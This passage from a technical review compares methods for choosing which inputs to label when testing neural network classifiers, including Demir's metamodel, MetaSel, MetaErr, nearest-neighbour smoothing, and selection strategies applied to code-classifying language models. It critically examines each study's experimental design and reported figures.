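| Transformed | 2,000 | 2,000 each blurred, changed in brightness, shifted and rotated |
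| Adversarial | 2,000 | 2,000 from each of three attacks |

Demir made two versions of the altered pools, one with out-of-distribution images and one without. To identify these images, Demir used a new filter based on a vision transformer pretrained on a large photo collection and fine-tuned on each training set. The filter measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images in each class, and takes the shortest distance. Demir chose it because it is good at recognising images that differ only moderately from the training data, as blurred or rotated images tend to.

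Demir and colleagues compared the metamodel with each of its input scores used alone, DeepGini, both kinds of surprise adequacy, and MCP, which selects evenly across pairs of easily confused classes. They conclude that the metamodel ranks the pools effectively and outperforms the existing methods in the comparison.

None of those competing methods learned from the 5,000 labelled images. Comparing the metamodel with each input score alone tests whether two scores are better than one, but it cannot separate the benefit of adding the second score from that of fitting the weights. A useful control would rank images by disagreement count and break ties by least confidence, which requires the same five extra networks but no labels. If it did as well as the metamodel, the tester could use the labels for something else.

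Demir's comparison also omits the ensemble's own entropy, although that entropy ranked second, behind distance-based surprise, on ResNet-32's combined pool in the earlier experiment. Like the disagreement count, it requires an ensemble but no labelled data.

Some of the mispredictions on the generated CIFAR-100 images may be errors of the generator. Demir labelled the generated MNIST and CIFAR-10 images by hand, but labelled each CIFAR-100 image with the class the generator was meant to produce. If the generator was meant to produce an otter but the image looks more like a seal, a classifier that predicts "seal" is counted as wrong.

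### An independent test on fine-tuned models

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues later used the metamodel as one of ten baselines for their method, MetaSel. They had no stake in the metamodel performing well, so their results for it are a useful check on Demir's.

They began with four networks trained on ordinary images: LeNet-5 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet152 on CIFAR-100. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of each network on images with each type and strength of corruption. The seven types were brightness, saturation, spatter, contrast, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and speckle noise. They dropped corruptions too severe for fine-tuning to produce an accurate model, which left 68 fine-tuned models. The pool for each model was a full test set of 10,000 images with the matching corruption.

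Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compared the methods on the 23 models with a medium level of corruption, at budgets of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the pool, which makes 92 cases. MetaSel had the highest TRC in 89 of them and tied for the highest in the other three. The next table shows how often each other method came second or tied with MetaSel.

| Dataset | Cases | Metamodel | DATIS | Nearest-neighbour smoothing | Score from a single output | TestRank |
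|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 92 | 43 | 27 | 15 | 6 | 1 |

DATIS finds the training images most similar to a new image and checks whether their correct labels support the model's prediction, giving closer images more weight. If "cat" has 0.6 of the weighted support and "dog" has 0.3, a prediction of "cat" scores 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and a prediction of "dog" scores 0.6/0.3 = 2, so an image predicted to be "dog" would rank higher for labelling. Nearest-neighbour smoothing, from *In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection* (2023), mixes the model's output on an image with its outputs on similar images in the pool.

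The metamodel was the most frequent runner-up, and least confidence, margin and DeepGini together came second only six times, all on MNIST. This supports Demir's conclusion that the metamodel usually improves on a score from a single output. The 92 cases are not independent, though, because the four budgets for each model use the same ranking. A method that ranks one pool well can easily come second four times.

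The metamodel's results were also uneven. On MNIST it came second in only 6 of 28 cases, possibly because an accurate digit classifier makes few errors for it to learn from. With spatter, which imitates splashes on a lens, it did not come second on any of the four datasets, while DATIS did in 12 of 16 cases. The metamodel's TRC fell below 0.3 for some models, and Abbasishahkoo and colleagues single out CIFAR-100 with spatter as a particularly poor result. MetaSel's TRC was never below 0.61 in the medium-corruption cases.

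The spatter results fit the earlier concern that an alteration may mislead the ensemble members more than the model under test, but nobody has checked whether this happened here. The researchers do not say how they trained the members. Training them from scratch on the small set of corrupted images would have made it more likely, because the researchers chose the size of that set so that a network trained on it from scratch would be less accurate than the fine-tuned one.

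The metamodel's running time depends heavily on the network. Ranking 10,000 digits took 9 seconds with the metamodel, 10 with MetaSel and 80 with TestRank. On CIFAR-10, the times were 25, 51 and 92 seconds, respectively. With ResNet152 on CIFAR-100, the metamodel was the slowest method at 382 seconds, because every image had to pass through five more copies of a very deep network. MetaSel took 278 seconds, TestRank 118 and DATIS 91.

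### What MetaSel gets from the parent network

MetaSel runs each image through both the fine-tuned model and its parent, the network from which the developers started. If the two respond similarly, fine-tuning probably left the relevant part of the decision boundary alone, and the fine-tuned model's prediction is more likely to be right. If they respond differently, the image probably lies where fine-tuning moved the boundary. This resembles the disagreement count, but it compares the model with a network that the developers already have.

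MetaSel's error predictor is a small neural network with one convolutional layer and two or three fully connected ones. It takes six kinds of input:

- the logits of the parent
- the logits of the fine-tuned model
- the difference between the two sets of logits
- whether the two networks predict different classes
- a familiarity score for the image, computed from the parent
- the same familiarity score, computed from the fine-tuned model

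The familiarity scores come from ODIN, an out-of-distribution detector. An image unfamiliar to both the fine-tuned model and its parent should be the riskiest. If an image is unfamiliar only to the fine-tuned model, what the parent learned may still help.

Suppose the parent gives a photograph logits of 6 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and the fine-tuned model gives it 3.1 and 3.0. Both predict "cat", so a count of disagreements would be 0. The logit differences of −2.9 and +1.0 show that fine-tuning has almost reversed the prediction. Class probabilities also lose information about how high the logits are overall, because adding 4 to both of the parent's logits would leave its softmax output unchanged.

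### How large the gains are

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report MetaSel's advantage as a percentage improvement, but they define it in an unusual way:

improvement = (MetaSel's TRC − rival's TRC) / (1 − rival's TRC).

The percentage improvement is the share of the gap between the rival method and a perfect selection that MetaSel closes. Suppose a tester labels 100 images from a pool with more than 100 mispredictions. If the rival method finds 80 mispredictions and MetaSel finds 90, the improvement is 0.10/0.20 = 50%, although MetaSel found only 12.5% more mispredictions.

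The table gives the average improvement over the three most frequent runners-up at weak and strong corruption, and also over the metamodel at medium corruption.

| Rival and level of corruption | 1% budget | 3% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metamodel, weak | 45.07% | 41.29% | 37.22% | 30.97% |
| Metamodel, medium | 45.77% | 42.37% | 41.06% | 33.36% |
| Metamodel, strong | 41.23% | 35.72% | 34.70% | 28.46% |
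| DATIS, weak | 36.74% | 39.17% | 38.86% | 37.90% |
| DATIS, strong | 38.42% | 31.55% | 35.61% | 35.99% |
| Nearest-neighbour smoothing, weak | 56.18% | 48.38% | 44.02% | 38.87% |
| Nearest-neighbour smoothing, strong | 53.46% | 45.45% | 42.45% | 33.42% |

MetaSel's average improvements range from 28.46% to 56.18%. Its average improvement at medium corruption was smaller when compared with the second-best method in each case, between 27.7% and 33.35% depending on the budget.

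The metamodel most often ranked second, but DATIS was closer to MetaSel on average at budgets of 1% and 3%, under both weak and strong corruption. At 5% and 10%, the metamodel was closer. A few very bad results, such as those with spatter, could explain this pattern. A tester with only 100 to 300 labels might therefore prefer DATIS, which also needs no ensemble.

Individual percentages at the smallest budget can depend on very few images. On MNIST with the saturation corruption, the improvement over the runner-up at a budget of 100 images was 7.7%, which would fit a runner-up that fell 13 mispredictions short of a perfect selection and a MetaSel ranking that fell 12 short. The researchers also report that MetaSel's advantage over every rival is statistically significant, but their paired test combines TRC values from different budgets. These values are not independent, because the selection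 at 10% contains the whole selection at 5%. The consistency of the advantage across 68 models is better evidence that MetaSel ranked these pools best.

### Whether MetaSel and its rivals had the same labels

MetaSel's lead could come from the parent network's outputs, its more flexible predictor or its labelled data. In a preliminary study, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues removed input features one at a time and found that each contributed, which suggests that the parent's outputs help. They did not report a version of Demir's logistic regression that also receives the parent's outputs, which would have separated the benefit of those outputs from the benefit of a more flexible predictor.

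The labels are harder to assess. MetaSel trains on two sets of labelled images. The first, the fine-tuning set, contains between 6,000 and 20,000 corrupted images, depending on the dataset. The model under test has already trained on these images and probably gets most of them right, so they are not ideal examples. The second set contains clean images from the parent model's test set that are similar enough to the corrupted ones according to ODIN. Adding the second set made MetaSel more accurate, so part of its performance comes from extra labels.

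Most of the ten rivals cannot learn from labelled errors, but the metamodel and TestRank can. The researchers say they followed the setups in the original papers, but do not specify which labelled images they used to train these two. If they trained the metamodel only on the fine-tuning set, it had few errors to learn from and MetaSel had a clear advantage. The comparison was more even if they used half of the clean test set, as in Demir's experiment.

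MetaSel's training images also overlap with the pools. For example, CIFAR-10-C consists of corrupted copies of the standard CIFAR-10 test images, and MetaSel takes its extra examples from the clean originals. Before ranking a brightened photograph of a frog, MetaSel may already have learned from the clean version whether the fine-tuned model gets that frog wrong. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe no step that removes such pairs and do not discuss the issue among the threats to their results.

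MetaSel's inputs are numbers derived from the logits rather than the images, 30 in a ten-class task and 300 in a 100-class task. A neural network could use these to recognise some images, especially when the corruption is mild and barely changes the logits. Demir's regression fits only three numbers, so it could hardly memorise individual photographs even if it had trained on the same ones. The overlap could therefore favour MetaSel over the metamodel, though its effect is unknown. Demir avoided the problem by making altered images only from the half of the test set that the metamodel had not used. Repeating the MetaSel experiment with the same kind of split would show how much of the gain remains. It would also be closer to practice, where a pool rarely consists of altered copies of already labelled images.

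### Predictors that use neighbours, raw images or the classifier's own input

Other learned predictors differ from Demir's mainly in their inputs. TestRank (2021) adds information about an image's neighbours. *MetaErr* (Totakura and Chakraborty, 2026) trains a second network to predict errors from the image alone. *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (Tran, Sander and colleagues, 2025) builds three metamodels for a classifier that detects attacks in network traffic.

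| Predictor | What it takes as input | What the tester must compute for each new input |
|---|---|---|
| Demir's metamodel | an uncertainty score and the disagreement count | outputs of the model under test and five ensemble members |
| MetaSel | logits and familiarity scores from two networks | outputs of the model under test and its parent, plus ODIN scores |
| TestRank | logits and relations to the nearest neighbours | output of the model under test, and a search for similar inputs |
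| MetaErr | the image | output of the error predictor only |
| Intrusion-detection metamodels | the classifier's input features, plus probabilities or measures of feature importance | output of the classifier, and in some versions the importance of each feature |

TestRank connects similar images in a graph, and a graph neural network turns each image's connections into features. A second classifier combines these features with the logits of the model under test to predict whether the model is wrong. To find similar images, TestRank needs a separate network trained to represent images, and it compares each test image with every image in the training and test sets.

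This added complexity brought little benefit in the tests by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues. TestRank came second once, while nearest-neighbour smoothing came second 15 times and DATIS 27 times. Those two methods also use neighbouring images but do not train an error predictor, so the benefit in these tests seems to come from the information about neighbours rather than from learning how to use it. Counting second places is a crude comparison, since TestRank could have been a close third many times. The result may also depend on how well the separate network represents the images.

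### MetaErr: predicting errors from the image alone

MetaErr should isolate the effect of learning unusually well. Its error predictor, a ResNet50, learns from the errors that the model under test makes on a held-out part of the training data. When it predicts whether the model is wrong on an image, it doesn't receive the model's output for that image. It therefore has less information about the model's prediction than least confidence does, so any advantage over least confidence must come from what it learned from the labelled images.

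Totakura and Chakraborty deliberately used weak GoogLeNet classifiers, which were right on 64.08% of CIFAR-10 images, 23.16% of CIFAR-100 images and 19.55% of images in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They ranked the predictions on each test set from most to least likely to be correct and measured the classifier's accuracy on the top part of the ranking. A tester would label the images at the bottom.

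On CIFAR-100, MetaErr appears to beat ranking by the highest class probability by about one point at most cut-offs, and averaging the two appears to work better still. The classifier's overall accuracy limits these figures. If a classifier is right on 23.16% of all images, the top 30% of the list cannot have an accuracy above 23.16/0.30 = 77.20%, even if it contains every correct prediction. The last column below gives this limit.

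| Share of CIFAR-100 images kept | Highest class probability | MetaErr | Average of the two | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76.19% | 77.19% | 78.15% | 77.20% |
| 50% | 45.11% | 46.31% | 46.86% | 46.32% |
| 70% | 32.18% | 33.08% | 33.71% | 33.09% |
| 90% | 24.96% | 25.73% | 26.46% | 25.73% |

The combined ranking exceeds the limit in every row, which is impossible. MetaErr's figures are within about 0.01 points of the limit, which would mean that MetaErr separated the classifier's correct and incorrect predictions almost perfectly using only the images. The plain class probabilities also come suspiciously close to a perfect ranking for a classifier that is wrong on three quarters of the images. Two other uncertainty methods exceed the limit at some cut-offs as well. Something in the data or the calculation must be wrong, so the reported gain of about one point is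 not evidence that learning helps.

In a second experiment, Totakura and Chakraborty compare MetaErr with competing methods on semi-supervised learning, giving each the same number of labels. In semi-supervised learning, a network trained on a few labelled images assigns labels to many others and then trains on those too. MetaErr selects the assigned labels that are probably right. To keep the comparison fair, it uses half of the human-labelled images to train the classifier and half to train the error predictor, while the competing methods use all of them to train the classifier.

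With human labels for 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, final accuracy was 47.42% with MetaErr and 45.55% with the best rival. MetaErr's lead was smaller with 5% of the images labeled (36.25% against 35.66%) and disappeared with 1% (16.95% against 17.01%). The figures are only as reliable as the rest of the paper, but the pattern makes sense. When labels are very scarce, taking half of them away from the classifier lowers accuracy about as much as a learned error predictor raises it. Finding mispredictions is a different task, but testers doing it face a similar choice about how to use their labels.

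### Metamodels for intrusion detection

Tran and colleagues worked with data packets instead of images. Their classifier compresses the 1,500 bytes of a packet's content into a smaller set of features. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, then uses these features to label the packet as normal traffic or a type of attack. A missed attack can be expensive, so an analyst would want to know which predictions to check.

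They compared two scores, margin and entropy, with three metamodels. (They call margin the "confidence score".) All three metamodels receive the classifier's own input features, and each adds something different:

- the class probabilities, sorted from highest to lowest, and the margin
- SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction
- information gain, another measure of how useful each feature is

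The metamodels consistently did better than margin and entropy on both the CIC-IDS-2017 and ACI-IoT-2023 datasets. These results are a useful addition to the image experiments because the kind of data and the classifier are both very different.

The comparison still does not isolate the effect of learning, because margin and entropy use only the class probabilities, while every metamodel also uses the packet's features. Suppose the classifier regularly and confidently mistakes one unusual kind of harmless traffic for an attack. Margin and entropy would rank those packets as unlikely to be misclassified, but a metamodel could learn from labelled examples that their combination of features often leads to an error. It would need both the features and the labels to do that, so the gain may well come from having the two together.

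A fourth metamodel, trained only on the sorted probabilities, would show how much a learned formula improves on margin and entropy when all three use the same information. It would also be useful to compare the metamodel with a classifier retrained on the same labels, since a classifier that has learned about the unusual traffic may stop making the error. This comparison matters most when an organisation moves the system to a new network. On ACI-IoT-2023, Tran and colleagues reused parts of a classifier trained on the other dataset and still needed about 16,000 labelled samples, roughly half of the training data, to outperform ordinary neural networks. Any labelled packets set aside for a metamodel would be unavailable for training the classifier.

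## Replication studies, from image classifiers to language models for code

Researchers who propose a selection method usually run the comparison that shows it performs best, and often use only one trained network of each design. They may set up their own method more carefully than the others. Networks trained from different random starts also misclassify different inputs, so a method that performs best on one network may not do so on another. In a replication, other researchers rebuild the experiment, ideally with many newly trained networks and some new data, and check whether the methods still rank in the same order.

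### DeepGini on 100 networks per dataset

Weiss and Tonella replicated the DeepGini experiments with their own code, written without consulting the original. Their four case studies were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and film reviews from IMDb, which a transformer classified as positive or negative. Each had an original test set and a harder one with corrupted inputs added, making eight test datasets.

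They trained 32,200 models in total, but only 400 of these, 100 per case study, bear on how well the methods find mispredictions. The other 31,800 appear to be networks retrained on the inputs that each method selected. (They compared 39 methods and random selection on eight datasets, 100 times each, which makes 32,000 retrained networks. Leaving out dropout on CIFAR-10 removes 200.)

Weiss and Tonella also replaced the adversarial images in the original experiments with inputs altered by corruptions such as noise, blur and typing errors. Softmax scores easily flag images that an attack has pushed only just past a decision boundary, which they thought gave DeepGini an unfair advantage over coverage and surprise. On MNIST, DeepGini's APFD was above 0.98 in the original experiments with adversarial images but 0.878 with corrupted ones.

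The table gives average APFD, with surprise adequacy in its distance-based form, the best of the surprise methods.

| Test dataset | DeepGini | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy | Monte Carlo dropout | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.974 | 0.925 |
| MNIST, corrupted | 0.878 | 0.881 | 0.886 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.697 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.860 | 0.837 | 0.767 |
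| Fashion-MNIST, corrupted | 0.724 | 0.723 | 0.718 | 0.725 | 0.731 | 0.715 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.709 | 0.708 | 0.706 | 0.710 | – | 0.612 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.685 | 0.690 | – | 0.579 |
| IMDb | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0.735 | 0.604 | 0.662 |
| IMDb, corrupted | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.566 | 0.652 |

DeepGini again outperformed surprise and coverage in the replication. Its lead over surprise was between 0.057 and 0.097 on the original test sets. On the corrupted ones, the lead varied much more, from 0.009 on Fashion-MNIST to 0.181 on MNIST. Most neuron coverage methods did about as well as a random order, and some did worse.

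However, DeepGini had no advantage over least confidence or entropy. Weiss and Tonella compared every pair of methods across the trained networks, correcting for the 741 comparisons. They measured effect size with the Vargha–Delaney statistic, which is 0.5 when two methods win equally often and 1 when one always wins. DeepGini, least confidence and entropy all beat coverage and surprise with very large effects, but the differences among the three were negligible. The statistic measures how consistently a method wins, not by how much, so testers also need the APFD gaps to judge whether a win matters.

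Monte Carlo dropout did best on the corrupted clothing and digit sets, but it needed 200 runs per input and did badly on the film reviews. Weiss and Tonella scored each input by how many runs differed from the most common prediction. Reviews on which all 200 runs agreed would therefore tie for last place, which may partly explain the poor result.

The APFD values also suggest that uncertainty identifies errors better on some tasks than others. Adjusting for the approximate error rates gives a normalised APFD of about 0.99 on MNIST, 0.90 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.80 on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 on IMDb. The IMDb classifier was about 84% accurate and the CIFAR-10 network only 69%, so a more accurate model does not always rank its errors better.

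### Smoothing an output over similar inputs

*In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection*, by Bao, Sha and colleagues, compared simple scores with TestRank, the learned error predictor that uses neighbouring images. They suspected that much of TestRank's benefit came from looking at similar inputs, and that a tester could get that benefit without training anything.

Their method, nearest-neighbour smoothing, finds the k inputs in the pool most similar to the one being scored, and mixes the model's output on that input, p, with its average output on the neighbours, q:

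smoothed output = α × p + (1 − α) × q.

They used k = 10 and α = 0.5, then computed least confidence, margin, entropy or DeepGini from the smoothed output as usual. The method needs no labels because q contains the model's predictions on the neighbours rather than their correct classes.

In one of their examples, the network classifies a photograph of a horse as a bird with a probability of 0.99. It classifies the five most similar photographs as horses, each with a probability of at least 0.99. Smoothing over these five would bring "bird" and "horse" to about 0.5 each, so least confidence would rise from 0.01 to about 0.5 and the photograph would move from the end of the queue to near the front. A photograph of an aeroplane that the network recognises with a probability of only 0.32 moves towards the end of the queue, because its neighbours average 0.98 for "airplane" and smoothing raises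 its probability to 0.65.

Expanding the DeepGini formula shows what smoothing adds. With α = 0.5,

DeepGini(smoothed) = ¼ DeepGini(p) + ¼ DeepGini(q) + ½ (1 − Σ p_i q_i).

The last term is the probability that a class drawn from the model's output on the input differs from one drawn from the average of its outputs on the neighbours. It measures disagreement, as an ensemble does, but uses one model's outputs on several inputs instead of several models.

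Bao and colleagues also argue that the formula makes the selection more diverse by penalising an input once its neighbours have been selected. That doesn't follow from their procedure, which computes each score once and never updates it. Smoothing may even make the selection less diverse, since neighbouring inputs share part of their scores and so tend to be ranked close together.

They tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets, and found similar inputs using either the internal features of the model under test or those of a separate network trained without labels. The table shows APFD averaged over the three networks for each dataset. STL-10 is a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

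| Dataset | DeepGini | Smoothed, model's own features | Smoothed, separate features | TestRank | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.933 | 0.954 | 0.949 | 0.911 | 0.981 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.926 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.695 | 0.710 | 0.748 | 0.742 | 0.836 |
| SVHN | 0.843 | 0.884 | 0.851 | 0.860 | 0.924 |
| STL-10 | 0.642 | 0.646 | 0.704 | 0.690 | 0.787 |

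Some version of smoothing had the highest APFD on 12 of the 15 networks, and TestRank had the highest on the other three. This comparison favors smoothing because it uses the best of eight versions against a single version of TestRank, while a tester has to choose a version in advance. The table offers some guidance for that choice. The model's own features worked better on MNIST and SVHN, where the networks were mostly accurate, and separate features worked much better on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, where accuracy was between 54% and 70%. A weak network's features are probably also a poor measure of which photographs are alike.

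Smoothing needed fewer labels and less time than TestRank. TestRank trained on between 1,500 and 10,000 labelled inputs and took 759 seconds to rank the MNIST pool, compared with 18 seconds for smoothing with the model's own features.

The benefit was less reliable on altered images. Smoothing with the model's own features raised DeepGini's average APFD from 0.783 to 0.838 on corrupted digits but did not improve it on corrupted clothing images. On adversarial images, a surprise method beat every version of smoothing for 10 of the 15 networks. Smoothing with separate features lowered one SVHN network's APFD from 0.666 to 0.455, which is worse than a random order.

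Li, Chen and colleagues later tested smoothing again in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*. They were proposing another method, so they had no stake in whether smoothing beat DeepGini. On the original test sets, smoothing lowered DeepGini's APFD for five of six datasets, most on Fashion-MNIST (from 0.837 to 0.806). On pools with adversarial images, it raised APFD for all four image datasets, though by only 0.002 on ImageNet-100. Their CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST networks were more accurate than those of Bao and colleagues, so the earlier gains on ordinary images may depend on testing rather weak classifiers.

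The same experiments extend the main result of Weiss and Tonella to larger models and more classes. Margin and entropy had an average rank of 5.8 over 18 pools. Among the existing methods, only PRIMA matched this, and it could run on just nine of the pools. Entropy did slightly worse than the other three scores on ImageNet-100 (0.862, compared with 0.870 for margin), and it also did worse than them when Li and colleagues corrupted or attacked the images. This fits the theory, since entropy gives extra weight to small probabilities and a model with 100 classes has many of them.

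### Seventeen language models that classify code

Asgari and colleagues asked whether findings from image classifiers also hold for language models that classify source code. On three tasks, they tested 17 fine-tuned models from public sources, based on 12 pretrained ones.

| Task | What the model decides | Models | Pool size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | whether two pieces of Java code do the same thing | 3 | 415,416 | 65.65% to 99.00% |
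| Vulnerability detection | whether a C function has a security flaw | 5 | 2,732 | 45.97% to 68.70% |
| Technical debt | whether, or in what way, code has maintenance problems its developers have admitted | 9 | 1,255 | 41.91% to 74.82% |

They compared seven scores, which they call features. Four come from the model's output: confidence, margin, entropy and DeepGini. The other three are representation-based: likelihood-based surprise, distance-based surprise and Mahalanobis surprise. Mahalanobis surprise measures how far an input lies from the average of its predicted class, taking account of how widely that class is spread in each direction.

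They combined these scores with 12 selection strategies and added simple random selection as a thirteenth. Most of the 12 draw inputs at random with probabilities that depend on the score, or divide the pool into groups by score and sample from each. A tester can still estimate the model's accuracy from such a sample by correcting for the uneven chances of selection. For example, an input that was twice as likely to be selected as another counts half as much. None of the 12 strategies takes only the 200 most uncertain inputs, so the results show how much information the scores contain but do not measure how well plain uncertainty ranking would have done.

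Asgari and colleagues repeated each combination 30 times at five budgets from 50 to 800 labels, and give detailed results for 200.

### Mispredictions found, task by task

DeepEST had the best overall rank for finding mispredictions. It selects inputs one at a time, favouring those whose scores relate closely to the ones already selected, and occasionally picks at random to explore the rest of the pool. The table shows how many mispredictions it found with 200 labels. Every model mispredicts more than 200 inputs in its pool, so a perfect selection would find 200.

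| Score used by DeepEST | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Technical debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 76.3 | 94.8 | 101.8 |
| Margin | 76.6 | 94.5 | 101.9 |
| DeepGini | 71.3 | 95.2 | 102.5 |
| Entropy | 69.2 | 94.6 | 83.7 |
| Distance-based surprise | 88.4 | 74.9 | 119.3 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 63.0 | 76.9 | 105.6 |
| Mahalanobis surprise | 72.7 | 70.6 | 108.4 |
| Random selection, no score | 40.6 | 77.0 | 79.8 |

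Asgari and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores are the most reliable for finding failures, because margin and confidence had the best average ranks over all strategies, tasks and budgets. However, the best score varied by task. Uncertainty was clearly better for vulnerability detection, where all three surprise scores did no better than random selection. On the other two tasks, distance-based surprise found the most failures. The highest count for technical debt, 126.2, came from combining distance-based surprise with a strategy that gives more labels to groups in which it has already found many errors.

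The gains over random selection also varied by task. When it used confidence to select inputs, DeepEST found 88% more mispredictions than random selection in clone detection, 28% more in technical debt and 23% more in vulnerability detection.

The clone detection averages don't show what seems to be a large difference between accurate and inaccurate models. ModernBERT is right on 99% of the pairs, so 200 random pairs would contain about two of its errors. With confidence, a strategy called RHC sampling found an average of 83 mispredictions over the three models, with an interquartile range of only 4. For three models, such a narrow range implies nearly 80 mispredictions even on ModernBERT. With distance-based surprise, the average was 97 but the interquartile range was 78, which suggests few mispredictions on one model and well over 100 on another. These inferences assume that the ranges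 describe differences between models, as the one for random selection appears to. Confidence may therefore be the safer choice when errors are rare, even though surprise has the higher average.

Once the model has run, uncertainty scores take almost no time to compute. In vulnerability detection, running the model on 1,000 functions took 142 seconds, while computing the surprise scores took about 3 seconds and the uncertainty scores 0.02 seconds.

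### Estimating accuracy from the same labels

The strategies that found the most mispredictions gave poor estimates of accuracy. The best estimates came from strategies that divide the pool into groups that together cover the whole range of a score, then sample at random within each group. The best of these, KCenterHT, found barely more mispredictions than random selection. The error in the next table is the root mean squared difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, with 200 labels.

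| Strategy | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Technical debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| KCenterHT, best and worst score | 1.9 to 2.3 | 2.8 to 3.3 | 2.1 to 3.0 |
| DeepEST, best and worst score | 4.9 to 5.9 | 8.4 to 9.6 | 4.9 to 8.8 |
| RHC sampling, best and worst score | 8.5 to 11.3 | 12.5 to 16.7 | 6.1 to 13.2 |

The error of a random sample shrinks with the square root of its size, so random selection would need about 350 labels to match KCenterHT's best result on clone detection. That result comes from choosing the best score after seeing the results, so a tester should expect a somewhat smaller gain.

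Asgari and colleagues found that representation-based scores were generally better for estimating accuracy, with likelihood-based and Mahalanobis surprise ranking highest overall. For KCenterHT, though, the choice of score made little difference. Its error was lowest with output scores for clone detection (confidence) and vulnerability detection (entropy). Distance-based surprise was best only for technical debt. When estimating accuracy, the sampling method seems to matter more than the score.

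### Checking the scores against two-class theory

Ten of the 17 models have two classes, including all the models for clone and vulnerability detection. With two classes, confidence, margin, entropy and DeepGini all rank the inputs in the same order, so any difference in their results must come from how a strategy uses their values, from the implementation, or from chance.

Some of the results match this exactly. MCUCB found 82.17 mispredictions in vulnerability detection with each of the four scores, as expected if it forms its groups from the order of the inputs. Systematic sampling, which selects inputs with probabilities proportional to their scores, found 89.48 with either confidence or margin. In a two-class model, one minus the margin is exactly twice the least confidence, so each input has the same chance of selection under either score.

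Entropy and DeepGini rise with least confidence, but not in proportion to it, so the choice of score changes how often proportional sampling draws each input. Suppose two code functions have least-confidence scores of 0.4 and 0.1. The first is then 4 times as likely to be drawn under least confidence, 2.7 times under DeepGini and 2.1 times under entropy. Least confidence concentrates the labels most on uncertain inputs, so it should find the most mispredictions and entropy the fewest. The results of four strategies that sample in roughly this way mostly follow that order.

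| Strategy | Clones: confidence | Clones: DeepGini | Clones: entropy | Vulnerabilities: confidence | Vulnerabilities: DeepGini | Vulnerabilities: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unequal-probability sampling | 44.5 | 43.9 | 42.8 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 81.4 |
| Two-stage sampling | 51.7 | 49.7 | 48.3 | 90.6 | 89.5 | 88.1 |
| Systematic sampling | 59.7 | 57.5 | 52.1 | 89.5 | 90.3 | 87.5 |
| Balanced sampling | 60.2 | 57.4 | 51.0 | 90.5 | 88.0 | 87.0 |

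The last two rows also show roughly how much the counts vary by chance. Systematic and balanced sampling select inputs in the same way and differ only in how they estimate accuracy afterwards, yet their counts differ by up to 2.4 mispredictions. A gap of that size between other methods is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

In clone detection, confidence and margin contain the same information, so RHC sampling should select inputs with the same probabilities whichever score it uses. But it found 83.4 mispredictions with confidence and 91.5 with margin. The gap is large for chance alone, so the implementation is the more likely cause. Part of the overall ranking of the four output scores therefore reflects how the selection strategies process the scores.

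Most of the technical debt models allow a piece of code to have several kinds of debt at once, so each label gets its own probability, and these need not add up to 1. Asgari and colleagues still apply the usual formulas. The entropy term −p log p is then 0.23 for a label with a probability of 0.1 and 0.09 for one with 0.9, although the model is equally sure about both. This may be why entropy did so much worse than confidence on this task. Confidence, however, depends only on the most probable label, so it can miss uncertainty about the others.

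### Confidence in a model that is barely accurate

The ModernBERT model for vulnerability detection classifies 45.97% of the test functions correctly. The test set has 1,255 vulnerable functions and 1,477 that are not vulnerable (Coimbra, Reis and colleagues, 2021, *On using distributed representations of source code*). Answering "vulnerable" every time would be right on 1,255 of the 2,732 functions, or 45.94%. ModernBERT is right on 1,256, so it probably answers "vulnerable" for nearly every function. Always answering "not vulnerable" would be right on 54.06%.

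A two-class model that is right less than half the time cannot be calibrated, because the higher of its two class probabilities is always at least 0.5. ModernBERT's confidence is therefore too high on average, whatever its individual outputs, and the argument that least confidence equals the chance of an error does not apply to it. CodeLLaMA-7B, one of the two-class technical debt models, has the same problem, with an accuracy of 43.75%.

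The ranking could still be useful. Suppose the model answers "vulnerable" for every function, with probabilities from 0.51 to 0.99, and the functions near 0.51 are less likely to be vulnerable. The least confident predictions would be wrong most often, so labelling them first would work. The model would have learned something about vulnerability but would be applying the wrong cut-off. If the probabilities are unrelated to the correct answers, ranking by confidence is no better than random selection. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases, but a tester could label a small sample and check whether the less confident predictions in it are wrong more often.

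A random sample of 200 functions would contain about 108 that ModernBERT mispredicts, more than DeepEST found on average across the five vulnerability models. Finding many errors in a model this weak is easy, and developers learn little from it beyond what they could learn from the model's accuracy.

The other four models are better but still modest, with accuracies between 64% and 69%. Such accuracies are typical of the benchmark. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) lists CodeBERT at 62.08%. The gain from uncertainty in vulnerability detection may therefore be small partly because these models are weak at the task, and selection might work better on a stronger model.

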